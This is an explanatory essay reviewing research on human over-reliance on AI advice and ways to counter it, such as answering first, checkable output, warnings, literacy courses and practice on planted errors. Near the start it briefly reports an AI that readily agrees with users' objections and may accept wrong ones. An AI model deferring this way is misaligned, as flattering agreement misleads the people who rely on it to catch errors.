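A student who wants a second opinion should start a new conversation and leave her own answer out of the prompt. If she asks the AI to confirm her answer, its agreement is weak evidence that the answer is correct.

A student also doesn't learn much when the AI accepts her objection. In the same trial, the AI described a patient with a temperature of 99.6 °F as having a fever. When one doctor objected, it agreed immediately and explained why the distinction mattered, but the doctor had already found the mistake. A model that agrees so readily may also agree with an objection that is wrong.

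Some people instead compare the results of several models, as one participant in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* does by opening them all together. Disagreement is a useful sign that something needs checking, but agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right if the models learned from similar material.

### Does answering first help?

Answering first is one kind of cognitive forcing, which means designing a task so that people must think before accepting the AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three kinds with 199 people online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions and explained them, but it misidentified the ingredient a quarter of the time.

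Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see it. The table combines the last three groups and shows how well participants picked the ingredient to remove.

| | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing | No AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI wrong: followed it | 64% | 48% | |
| AI wrong: chose correctly | 8% | 27% | 49% |
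| All questions: chose correctly | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of correct choices when the AI was wrong, but people who never saw the AI's suggestion did much better. The three kinds of forcing did not differ significantly, so there is no sign that committing to an answer worked better than having to wait.

Forcing also had drawbacks. People found those designs more complex, and when the AI was wrong, they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. On questions where the AI was wrong, forcing raised the rate of getting both ingredients right from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy effortful thinking, but made no significant difference among the rest (from 3% to 6%).

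Overall accuracy hardly changed, so the forcing groups must have lost roughly as many correct answers when the AI was right as they gained when it was wrong. The averages imply that they chose correctly about 67% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 72% for people who saw the suggestion immediately. At these rates, with an AI that was wrong only 1% of the time, forcing would have lowered overall accuracy from about 71% to 67%. The calculation is rough, and the five-point difference may be due to chance, but it suggests using forcing only for claims where a missed error would be much worse than a false alarm. Buçinca and colleagues similarly propose using it only in the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision.

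The trial by Everett and colleagues, which analysed 70 doctors, supports the same conclusion. Doctors averaged 75% by themselves, 85% when they saw the AI's analysis first, and 82% when they answered first and then saw it. The difference between the two AI groups was not significant, although the AI-first group did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone scored 87%, so anything that made doctors follow it more closely would tend to raise their average. The trial did not compare the two orders on cases where the AI was wrong, which is where answering first ought to help. Among doctors who answered first, scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12.

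*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which three other forcing methods failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. The 373 participants judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues tested cognitive forcing on longer AI-written work in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). They showed 214 people drafts for five writing tasks, each with the AI's plan. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Before giving a final judgement, one group had to name an assumption behind one of the steps, another had to say what would happen if a key step failed, and a third had to do both. A control group just clicked "Proceed".

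People who had to name an assumption missed fewer errors than those who got the what-if question, but no group differed significantly from the control group in over-reliance. The paper's summary overstates this result by saying that the assumptions question "most effectively reduced overreliance". After adjustment for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group was less likely than the control group to judge the work correctly. The two analyses conflict, so the experiment gives teachers no good reason to adopt either question.

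These prompts had no right or wrong answers, and a participant could respond to them without thinking about anything related to the error. This difference from answering first may matter, because someone who has written down her own list of steps can see that the AI's plan is missing one.

### Making a check easier

People also check more when checking is easy. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments in which 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route to that exit as an explanation. When the AI was wrong, its route passed through a wall.

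In small and medium mazes, a route highlighted on the picture made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In the largest mazes, it reduced over-reliance, because following a line is much easier than solving a maze of 50 by 50 squares. A list of directions ("left, left, up") gave the same information but took more effort to follow. People given the list accepted wrong answers more often than people given the line, and no less often than people given no explanation.

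Two further results support the idea that people weigh effort against reward. When the highlighted line turned blue after crossing a wall, participants accepted none of the wrong suggestions, although only 15 tried that version. Raising the bonus for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance.

A student can apply this by asking the AI for output that is easy to check. She can ask for the exact sentence and page that support a claim, a calculation that shows units at every step, or an example of what a program should return. Checks that she would otherwise skip then become worth the effort.

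However, the maze was on the screen, so a false route was visible. A student can compare an AI's quotation with its claim in a few seconds, but this shows only that the two are consistent. She still has to find the quotation in the source.

### When a citation seems to support a wrong answer

Even a real passage from a real source can mislead. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease. After answering each question, they saw the answer of an AI tool called CORA, along with passages it had retrieved from guidelines and textbooks. They rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own.

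Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. The next table covers the 219 decisions in which either the physician's first answer or CORA's was right, but not both.

| | At least one passage seemed to support CORA | No passage did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CORA right: physician switched to its answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
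| CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

These physicians had all answered first, yet they abandoned a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where CORA was wrong. In most of those cases, a passage seemed to support CORA's answer. Committing to an answer gives a person something to compare with the AI's answer, but she still has to work out which one to believe.

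The citations may not have caused the physicians to switch. The physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found the answer convincing may have read the passages more generously. Nobody assigned good and bad citations at random, and the drop from 92% to 35% is based on 48 decisions.

It was reasonable for the physicians to take the citations seriously. CORA was right on 93% of questions when most of the physicians rating them saw support in a passage, and on 66% otherwise. In the 219 cases where a physician and CORA disagreed, a physician who always switched to CORA's answer would have been right 171 times, compared with 141 for the actual physicians. Being more suspicious of CORA in general would have lowered their average accuracy.

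A supporting passage mainly made the physicians more willing to accept CORA's answers, whether right or wrong (in signal detection terms, it shifted their criterion). Without a passage, they resisted 92% of the wrong answers but also failed to adopt 66% of the right ones. With one, they resisted 35% of the wrong answers and failed to adopt 23% of the right ones. They needed a better way to tell right answers from wrong ones. Chanda and colleagues suggest looking at whether the passage contains the fact that would make the answer correct, because a passage can be about the right disease and the right drug without containing it.

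A student might guard against this by writing down, before she opens a passage, what it would have to say to prove the claim. For the *Conley* claim, the passage would have to state the rule, come from the court itself and still be in force. A long, relevant discussion of dismissals would not be enough. This precaution is untested, but it gives her specific conditions to check instead of a vague question about whether the passage supports the claim.

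A student who is deciding whether to give up her own answer can also look for a source that the AI did not pick. The physicians could judge CORA's answer only by the passages it had selected, because their instructions forbade them to consult anything else.

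## What courses and warnings about AI mistakes achieve

The checks in the previous section help only if a student decides to use them. Universities usually encourage this with a warning that AI makes mistakes or with an AI literacy course, which teaches how AI systems work, where they fail and how to use them. Both can make people more suspicious of AI, but there is much less evidence that they help people tell its wrong answers from its right ones. Lessons on where a particular model fails look more promising, but they may go out of date with the next model.

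### Doctors with 20 hours of training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a mid-2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues of 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations alongside the usual reference sources. For 22 of the doctors, chosen at random, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. The trial's registration, copied in Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these errors as subtle but clinically significant, and as ones that trained doctors should be able to identify.

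Three physicians who did not know which group a doctor belonged to graded the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

| | No planted errors | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

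These averages cover all six cases. If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases without errors, it scored about 62% on the three with errors, on both measures. So the doctors probably reached the right diagnosis in most of the cases with errors. NEJM Clinician, which summarised the trial, reports that only about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT. If the errors had no effect on the doctors who didn't consult it, they lowered the scores of those who did by about 20 points instead of 14.

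The trial shows that wrong advice can still mislead doctors after 20 hours of training. It does not show whether the training helped, because there was no untrained group. The course halved the loss if untrained doctors would have lost 28 points, but made no difference if they would have lost 14. To measure the effect, researchers would have to give sound and flawed recommendations to both trained and untrained doctors and compare how much worse each group did with the flawed ones. The exercise by Hayden and colleagues also lacked an untrained group, because all of the medical students first heard a lecture on AI's abilities and limits.

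Because of the prevalence effect, the doctors might also have missed a larger share of the errors if only one recommendation in 100 had been wrong.

### Whether any bad adviser would do the same

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information from any adviser would have had a similar effect. If they are right, the trial measured the harm done by bad advice in general rather than automation bias.

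They are right about the design. The trial cannot isolate what the AI contributed, because no doctor received the same wrong advice from a colleague or a textbook. The trial also had no group that worked without advice. A doctor who spotted all three errors would still have had to solve those cases without help, while the other group had good recommendations for them. Some of the 14 points may therefore reflect missing help rather than misleading advice.

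The experiment with Greek teachers described earlier did vary the adviser, and most of the error the teachers left in harsh grades had nothing to do with AI. If doctors behave similarly, Zwaan and colleagues are mostly right, and AI adds a smaller effect.

The objection that a colleague could have caused the same mistake doesn't make the result less worrying, because the patient is still misdiagnosed, but it does affect what to teach. If people are generally poor at resisting confident advice, a course on how language models work addresses only a small part of the problem, and students need practice in testing advice from any source.

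### What the same doctors gain from AI

An earlier trial by the same group measured how much AI helps. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 60 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in using language models, diagnosed up to six cases with the usual resources. A randomly chosen half could also use a language model, which LUMS, Qazi's university, identifies as GPT-4o. Among the 58 who finished, those with the model scored 71.4% and those without it 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. Both groups took about ten minutes per case.

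Both groups in the trial had the training, but only one had the model, so the 27.5-point difference between them measures the benefit of access to the model. The paper concludes that AI education is critically needed, but the trial didn't test its effect.

Training may explain some of the contrast with an earlier American trial, but how much is unknown. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave doctors a model without a course like this one. The doctors scored 76% with the model and 74% without it, which was not a significant gain. Their high unaided score left them much less room to improve than doctors who scored 43%.

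In the Pakistani trial, the model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors using it, so they must have missed or overruled some of its good advice. In the later trial, bad AI advice made similarly trained doctors perform worse. Greater suspicion might reduce the harm from bad advice, but it would probably also lead doctors to miss or overrule more good advice.

### A comparison with untrained students

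The trials with doctors had no untrained group, but Puppart and Aru (2025) included one in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*. They randomly assigned Estonian students in their last year of school to read one of two texts. One explained how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it, with screenshots of real mistakes. The other was a brief, general introduction. The students then attempted eight maths puzzles, each shown with ChatGPT's answer. Four of the answers were wrong.

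| | Text about AI's limits (19 students) | General introduction (17 students) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers rejected (catch rate) | 51% | 44% |
| Right answers rejected (false alarms) | 37% | 19% |

The two groups' catch rates did not differ significantly, but the students who had read about AI's limits raised significantly more false alarms. The groups' average false-alarm rates were 0.78 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d). These students needed less evidence before they rejected an answer, and they were no better at telling wrong answers from right ones. Their sensitivity (d′) was about 0.4, compared with 0.7 in the other group, although the groups were too small to establish a real decline.

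At these rates, if a tool gave 10,000 answers and 100 were wrong, the longer text would help students catch 51 of the errors instead of 44, but they would also reject about 3,600 right answers instead of 1,900.

The study had only 36 students, so the text could plausibly have reduced acceptance of wrong answers by as much as 27 percentage points or increased it by as much as 13. Puppart and Aru also excluded five students who had rushed through the longer text. This removed careless readers from that group only, which should have made the text look more effective. Students spent an average of just over four minutes reading it, so a longer course might do better. However, Puppart and Aru cite an earlier experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and the rejection of good advice.

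Students who spotted a wrong answer from ChatGPT often still did not solve the puzzle, since knowing that ChatGPT makes mistakes did not teach them how to do the maths. Students faced a wrong answer 144 times. They accepted it 75 times, rejected it but then chose another wrong answer 47 times, and solved the puzzle 22 times.

### Warnings that AI can make mistakes

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested a warning like the one ChatGPT displays. They gave 186 fourth-year medical students three written cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After a student chose one, an explanation attributed to ChatGPT argued for the other, and the student could switch. Half the students saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information.

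Students switched 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it. The average weight of advice, which runs from 0 if people ignore an adviser to 1 if they adopt the advice completely, was 0.15, half the average in earlier research on advice. Kıyak and colleagues concluded that the students already gave ChatGPT's advice so little weight that a warning could hardly lower it further.

This is plausible, but the estimate is so imprecise that the warning could have roughly halved or doubled the rate of switching. The experiment also didn't measure whether students caught errors. Kıyak and colleagues deliberately gave the cases signs of both diagnoses, so switching was not necessarily a mistake.

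Warnings had more effect in some of the experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026). Participants pretended to be clinicians and classified pictures of tissue by whether they had more dark or light cells. A simulated AI labelled the first 60 samples. It got 50 right and ten wrong, and the ten all had the same 60–40 split of colours. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

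In the first experiment, with 175 university students, some participants were told that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, others that 80% were correct, and the rest were told neither. The second and third experiments, with 198 and 243 people recruited online, used a general warning that AI systems can make mistakes and be biased. The table shows how often participants misclassified the type of sample that the AI got wrong.

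| Experiment and message | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1: no information | 29% | 19% |
| 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2: no warning | 30% | 28% |
| 2: general warning | 17% | 14% |
| 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3: general warning, never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

In the first two experiments, participants who had been told about errors followed the bad advice less and did about as well as the others when the AI was right. Unlike the Estonian students, they had become better at telling good advice from bad. Vicente and Matute recommend stating the error rate instead of the accuracy, but the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups did not differ significantly.

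The third experiment was almost identical to the second, in which the warning had worked, but this time the warning mostly failed. It made almost no difference while the AI was on. Vicente and Matute still conclude that it protected people afterwards, because the unwarned group differed significantly from people who had never had the AI and the warned group did not. But the difference between the warned and unwarned groups, 15% against 24%, was not significant.

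#### Why the results differ

The tissue task was easy enough that people who never had the AI misclassified only 4% of the critical samples, so anyone who looked carefully after a warning could see that the AI was wrong. The medical students couldn't settle an ambiguous case by looking more carefully. A warning can help people catch errors only if they know how to check, and many students using AI to learn a subject don't yet know how.

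When participants saw the AI's advice may also matter. The medical students had committed to a diagnosis before they saw any advice, whereas participants in the tissue task saw the AI's label and the sample together. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which doctors and laypeople deferred to AI more when they saw its suggestion first. Participants in the tissue task may therefore have deferred more to begin with, which left more deference for a warning to reduce. The medical students had probably also seen ChatGPT's notice many times and learned to ignore it, though Kıyak and colleagues did not test this.

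Other research gives little reason to rely on general warnings. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed studies of how people handle AI errors and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. They also note that most studies record only whether people rely on an answer, so it is often unclear whether a warning made people doubt the answer or check it. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI* describes two image-classification experiments by Peters and Scharlau in which an instruction to question every piece of advice had hardly any effect on how people used it. However, participants' trust fell as the AI's advice got worse and did not fully recover when the advice improved.

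### What general knowledge adds

A warning can correct the belief that AI is never wrong, which gives a student a reason to check. Few students seem to need this correction, since most AI users in the King's College London survey had already found problems in the output. A general warning applies equally to every answer, so students cannot use it to decide which ones to doubt.

General knowledge about AI mistakes may be more useful before a student asks the AI anything. For example, a pharmacy student who learns to take questions about newborns to a pharmacist avoids some AI errors that she could not have caught. Ayre, Taba and colleagues showed Australian adults a short animation or a set of images about using ChatGPT for health questions (*Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT*). Both reduced people's intention to ask it about higher-risk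 situations without changing their intentions for lower-risk ones. That distinction is sensible, but people who are ill may not do what they said they would in a survey.

### A workshop with practice

Students may need to practise judging AI output as well as learn that it can be wrong. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) tested a two-hour workshop in a French school. Pupils aged 13 to 15 learned how language models produce text and why fluent answers can be wrong. In small groups, they then predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt if necessary. The practice topics differed from those in the test.

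Two days later, the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot's help. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, but the pupils did not know that three of the six prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

| | Workshop (76 pupils) | No workshop (40 pupils) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a complete prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
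| Average final score out of 20 | 11.38 | 10.29 |

The workshop had a large effect on follow-up questions (d = 0.80) but a much smaller one on final scores (about 0.3 standard deviations). Workshop pupils' judgements of whether the chatbot had answered correctly also depended more, appropriately, on whether the prompt was complete. However, they were not significantly better at telling complete prompts from incomplete ones (d′ of 0.53 compared with 0.28). Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop mainly made pupils more likely to act on a problem they had noticed.

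Pupils in the workshop group may already have differed from the others. The school's timetable determined which classes attended, and nobody measured science ability beforehand. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. The comparison of follow-up questions also includes only pupils who accepted an incomplete prompt, and the workshop changed which pupils accepted one.

The skill is also different from catching a rare silent error. An incomplete prompt tends to produce a vague or generic answer, which a reader can notice without knowing the right one. The usual remedy in the workshop was to ask the chatbot again, which works when it lacked information. But if the chatbot gives the standard adult dose for a patient with failing kidneys, a follow-up question may only produce a longer justification of that dose. Clerc and colleagues deliberately excluded checking facts against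 outside sources from the workshop.

Asking students how well they understand AI is a poor way to assess such a course. The pupils' ratings of their own thinking skills and their views of AI predicted neither their behaviour nor their scores. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes research in which people who knew more about AI overestimated their own performance with it more than others did.

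### Teaching where a particular model fails

A course could tell students which questions a model tends to get wrong. Blanchard and colleagues found this approach more promising than general warnings, though there is little evidence so far. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, tested it with 20 people, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends. Participants said whether they would use an AI for each of 20 multiple-choice questions. They then studied descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and judged the same questions again.

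Eighteen of the 20 participants became better at predicting when the model would fail, and the average improvement was large (d = 0.88). But the study had no comparison group that saw the questions twice without the lesson. One of the largest gains, from 0% to 63%, came on questions that matched none of the failure patterns taught. Learning the patterns can hardly explain that gain, so participants may have become more or less willing to use the model in general.

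The lesson also misled people on some subjects. Their accuracy in anticipating failures rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. Stringham and colleagues think participants applied the lesson's descriptions to questions that didn't clearly fit them. A student who learns that a tool is bad at "complex dosing" could similarly distrust its answer to a simple calculation with long numbers and trust its answer to a short question about a patient with kidney disease.

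An earlier study by Mozannar and colleagues, using the same descriptions, found that such lessons did not improve people's final answers when they worked with a language model. The two results are compatible, because someone can know that the model is unreliable on a question and still be unable to answer it. Predicting a failure is useful if the student can then look up the answer or ask somebody, but it may not help much in an exam or on a night shift with no one to ask.

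#### Why the patterns go out of date

Stringham and colleagues use two numbers to decide whether a pattern is worth teaching. Coverage is the share of the model's errors that fall within the pattern. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers within the pattern divided by the number of right ones. They set the minimum error ratio at 0.5, so a pattern qualifies only if the model gets at least a third of the questions in it wrong.

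They applied this test to 4,900 school maths problems, sorted by the skill each one required. For GPT-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model, five skills met the threshold and accounted for 37.6% of its errors. For the later GPT-4o, only one skill did, and it accounted for 11.2%, which left nearly 90% of errors outside the one pattern still worth teaching. By the same standard, at least four of the five lessons about the older model would have been wrong about the newer one. A student who had learned them would have avoided GPT-4o on problems it usually got right.

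Better models leave less room for such patterns. If a tool gets 1% of questions wrong, the questions it gets wrong a third of the time can make up at most 3% of the total, since a third of 3% is already 1%. A teacher can lower the threshold, and Stringham and colleagues suggest doing so where mistakes are dangerous. But if a tool is wrong on 5% of questions about kidney disease, telling students to avoid it there means giving up 19 right answers for each error avoided. It makes more sense to have them check those answers, which takes knowledge of kidney disease.

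A teacher can easily test whether a new model still makes a type of mistake that earlier models made by asking it ten questions of the relevant kind. A model that gets a third of such questions wrong has less than a 2% chance of answering all ten correctly, so ten right answers are a good reason to drop the warning about that mistake from the course. However, a model that is wrong 5% of the time would pass the same test about 60% of the time, so such answers still need checking where a mistake could cause serious harm.

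## Practice on material with planted errors

A student who practises on ordinary AI output sees very few mistakes. If a tool gets one dosing answer in 100 wrong and each answer takes four minutes to check, she has to spend about 40 hours checking 600 answers to come across six errors, and nobody can tell her how many she missed. A planted error is a mistake that a teacher deliberately puts into AI output, so the teacher knows where it is. With planted errors, the student can come across six in an hour and learn which ones she missed.

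### Training with a machine that fails

Two experiments at the Berlin Institute of Technology, with 24 participants each, tested whether people check an automated aid more carefully if it has failed during their training. Both used the simulated spacecraft described earlier, with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. In the first experiment, some trainees received wrong diagnoses during training, while the others only heard that the aid could fail. Those who had received wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly. However, according to Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, they did not look at the instruments any more often while the aid was reporting no problem.

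In their second experiment, Bahner and colleagues used missed alarms instead. During training, the aid failed to report two of ten faults to half of the trainees and reported all ten to the rest. The trainees with missed alarms wrote down every fault they noticed, and the experimenter told them how they had done after each 20-minute unit. Everyone had heard that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it.

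In the 100-minute test, the aid handled the first nine faults correctly. It then missed two of the next four and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last one.

| | Missed alarms in training | Warning only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Readings opened per minute before a fault | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Overlooked the first fault without an alarm | 18% | 80% |
| Overlooked the second fault without an alarm | 18% | 22% |
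| Accepted the wrong diagnosis | About three-quarters | About three-quarters |

Practice with missed alarms greatly reduced omission errors the first time the aid missed a fault in the test, but did not reduce commission errors. Trainees in both groups opened only about 60% of the readings they needed to check the aid's diagnosis, and most of them accepted it even though it was wrong.

The groups were very small. The percentages for overlooked faults fit groups of nine to 11 people, so the fall from 80% to 18% probably reflects eight people in one group and two in another. The direction of the effect is still believable, because the first experiment found the same pattern the other way round and the visual search experiments by Becker and colleagues found that practice on Ts did not help people find Os.

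It is less clear how narrow the effect is. A missed alarm and a wrong diagnosis are different types of failure, and they also call for different checks. A trainee finds a missed alarm by checking the instruments unprompted, and rejects a wrong diagnosis by comparing it with particular readings. She may have learned to carry out one of these checks rather than to recognise a type of failure. If so, practice on wrong doses might help a student catch wrong filing deadlines, since she can look both up, but would not help her notice a missing allergy warning.

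The trainees who had only heard the warning did almost as well as the others on the second missed alarm, presumably because they had learned the same lesson from the first. A first missed alarm on a hospital ward could injure a patient, so it is safer for students to learn that lesson from planted errors.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* claims that training cannot prevent automation bias. These results are consistent with that claim if "prevent" means "eliminate", because two of the 11 trainees who had practised with missed alarms still overlooked the first one in the test. But the claim is a poor reason not to train people. Everyone in the second experiment had received the warning, so the difference came from experiencing the failures and getting feedback on them. Training apparently can't protect people against failures that it leaves out.

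The benefit may also fade. In the later experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, seeing one wrong diagnosis early on seemed to protect students less after 20 correct diagnoses than after five, though the groups were too small to confirm this. Still, a student using an accurate chatbot may see 20 correct answers in an afternoon, so a single practice session at the start of a degree is unlikely to be enough.

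### Judging whole AI drafts

*Telling Students to Evaluate Does Not Make It Happen* (Fan and Chang, 2026) examined how students find mistakes in an AI-written report, a task closer to checking a chatbot's answer than the Berlin trainees' task of watching instruments. Fan and Chang randomly assigned 744 third-year undergraduates at a Chinese university to one of four ways of dividing work between student and AI, and 639 of them completed the final test.

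Over four weeks, the students wrote four reports of 2,500 to 3,000 words as graded coursework. In the sixth week of the study, everyone worked without AI. They wrote a new report, then searched a 1,200-word AI-written report for 12 planted errors. Four were citations to sources that did not exist or did not say what the report claimed. Four were errors of logic, such as reversing cause and effect, and four were conclusions the evidence did not support. Students got credit for an error only if they explained what was wrong.

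| How students and AI had divided the work | Planted errors caught | Score for new report (out of 24) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI drafted; student judged and revised | 61.2% | 16.0 |
| Student drafted; AI judged; student revised | 52.5% | 14.6 |
| Student drafted; AI revised; student accepted or rejected each change | 50.8% | 15.9 |
| No AI | 51.1% | 14.6 |

Students who had judged and revised whole AI drafts were significantly better at finding errors than each of the other groups. Their advantage over students who had worked without AI was 0.48 standard deviations, which means they found about 7.3 of the 12 errors instead of about 6.1. The analysis accounted for false alarms, so the gain doesn't come from simply marking more passages as errors. It was largest for false citations, though Fan and Chang found no reliable difference between the three kinds of error.

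Students who wrote four drafts themselves and had an AI check each one, as is commonly advised, were not measurably better at writing or at finding errors than students who had never used AI in the course.

Students who had accepted or rejected the AI's changes wrote just as well afterwards as those who had judged whole drafts, but they were no better than the no-AI group at finding errors. The AI had already chosen the passages for them to judge, so they got little practice in searching a text for problems, which Fan and Chang consider a plausible explanation. Fan and Chang also point out that these students had read less AI-written text and had less opportunity to go back over it, either of which could explain the result.

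The planted errors appeared only in the test. During the course, students worked on drafts containing only the mistakes that the model, Alibaba's Qwen 3.0, made on its own. The trial therefore supports practice in judging whole drafts, but it did not test whether planted errors and feedback on them would have produced a bigger gain. Even the best group missed 39% of the errors, so there was room for improvement.

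#### Handing the judging back to the AI

Students were supposed to judge the AI's drafts, but they could talk to the AI as they worked, and some asked it to do the judging. On average, 28% of their prompts asked the model to find or fix problems, with requests like "just fix it for me". These requests were more common among students who had reported in a pre-course questionnaire that they tended to leave judgement to AI. Each extra point on the questionnaire's five-point scale was associated with an increase of about seven percentage points in the share of these prompts.

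Across all four groups, each additional point on the scale for this tendency was associated with a catch rate about four percentage points lower. In writing, judging AI drafts had no detectable advantage over working without AI for roughly the third of students with the highest scores. Fan and Chang could not show that handing the judging back to the AI caused the weaker writing, because the share of prompts that did this did not statistically account for it.

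The tendency made no difference to writing scores among students who accepted or rejected the AI's changes. These students had to record each decision and a reason in a form, and they could not ask the AI. This was not planned as a test of blocking access to the AI, but it suggests that teachers should block access during checking practice instead of asking students not to use it.

#### What students felt, and what nobody measured

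Students' satisfaction with their own work was unrelated to how many errors they caught (r = 0.015). Their ratings of its quality were weakly related to how well they wrote, but not to how many errors they found after adjusting for ability and group. A course evaluation form would therefore be a poor guide to whether an exercise like this works. Nobody asked students directly whether they were missing errors, and they might have known if asked.

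The students took the final test immediately after the fourth report and were not tested again, so the gain could have disappeared within a month. They also knew they were looking for problems, and the text had about one error per 100 words. They would probably catch a smaller share of errors in ordinary work, where errors are rare and nobody has told them to look.

### Learning from mistakes in other subjects

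Long before chatbots existed, teachers used erroneous examples, which are worked solutions containing a mistake that students have to find, explain or correct. *A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research* (Alemdag, Eichelmann and Narciss, 2025) combined 177 results from 42 papers that compared erroneous examples with correct examples or ordinary problem-solving. The average benefit was small (g = 0.136 standard deviations) and would move an average student from the 50th to about the 55th percentile.

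The benefit was larger when the teaching material explained the error or prompted students to explain it themselves. Students may learn little from finding an error unless they also work out why it is wrong.

Some studies find no benefit from erroneous examples. Burr, Vorobeva and colleagues added them to an online fraction tutor for undergraduates, but the students did not learn more (*Supplementing problem solving with erroneous examples does not improve learning*). Correct examples have a better record. Learning and the Brain, a site for teachers, describes a meta-analysis in mathematics that found an average effect size of 0.48 for worked examples, with correct ones "particularly beneficial". So planted errors would be an inefficient way to introduce a topic, and a student should probably learn to calculate a dose before looking for wrong ones.

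#### Whether beginners need the error pointed out

Große and Renkl (2007) tested the effect of highlighting errors in probability problems. Novices learned significantly more when the errors were highlighted, but more advanced students did not benefit. In *Learning programming from erroneous worked-examples*, where errors were not highlighted, beginners were fairly good at correcting syntax errors, which break the rules for writing code, but rarely found errors in what the code did. Those errors had no effect on their learning.

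*Wrong answers, right learning*, a teaching guide from the University of Maine at Presque Isle, summarises a review of 40 studies. The review similarly found that the benefit depended on how much students already knew, how complex the task was and what help they got. The guide suggests introducing more error analysis as students gain expertise.

Highlighting an error removes the need to search for it, though, and students must eventually search alone. In the trial by Fan and Chang, students who judged only the passages an AI had picked out did not become better at finding errors. Highlighting therefore makes sense as a first step that the teacher soon drops.

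Wong (2023), in *Deliberate Erring Improves Far Transfer of Learning More Than Errorless Elaboration*, found that students who deliberately made errors and corrected them were better at applying what they had learned to distant topics than students who spotted and corrected other people's errors. A teacher could therefore have each student write a convincing wrong answer for a classmate to catch, which would also give the class new practice material.

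Students may not enjoy practising on material with planted errors. *More confusion and frustration, better learning* reports that erroneous examples left students more confused and frustrated but improved their learning.

#### Error management training

In error management training, people explore a task with little guidance and are told to welcome mistakes as a way to learn. *Effectiveness of Error Management Training*, by Keith and Frese, combined 24 studies with 2,183 participants. The method beat other kinds of training by 0.44 standard deviations on average. The advantage was 0.80 on tasks that required a new solution, but only 0.20 on tasks like those in the training.

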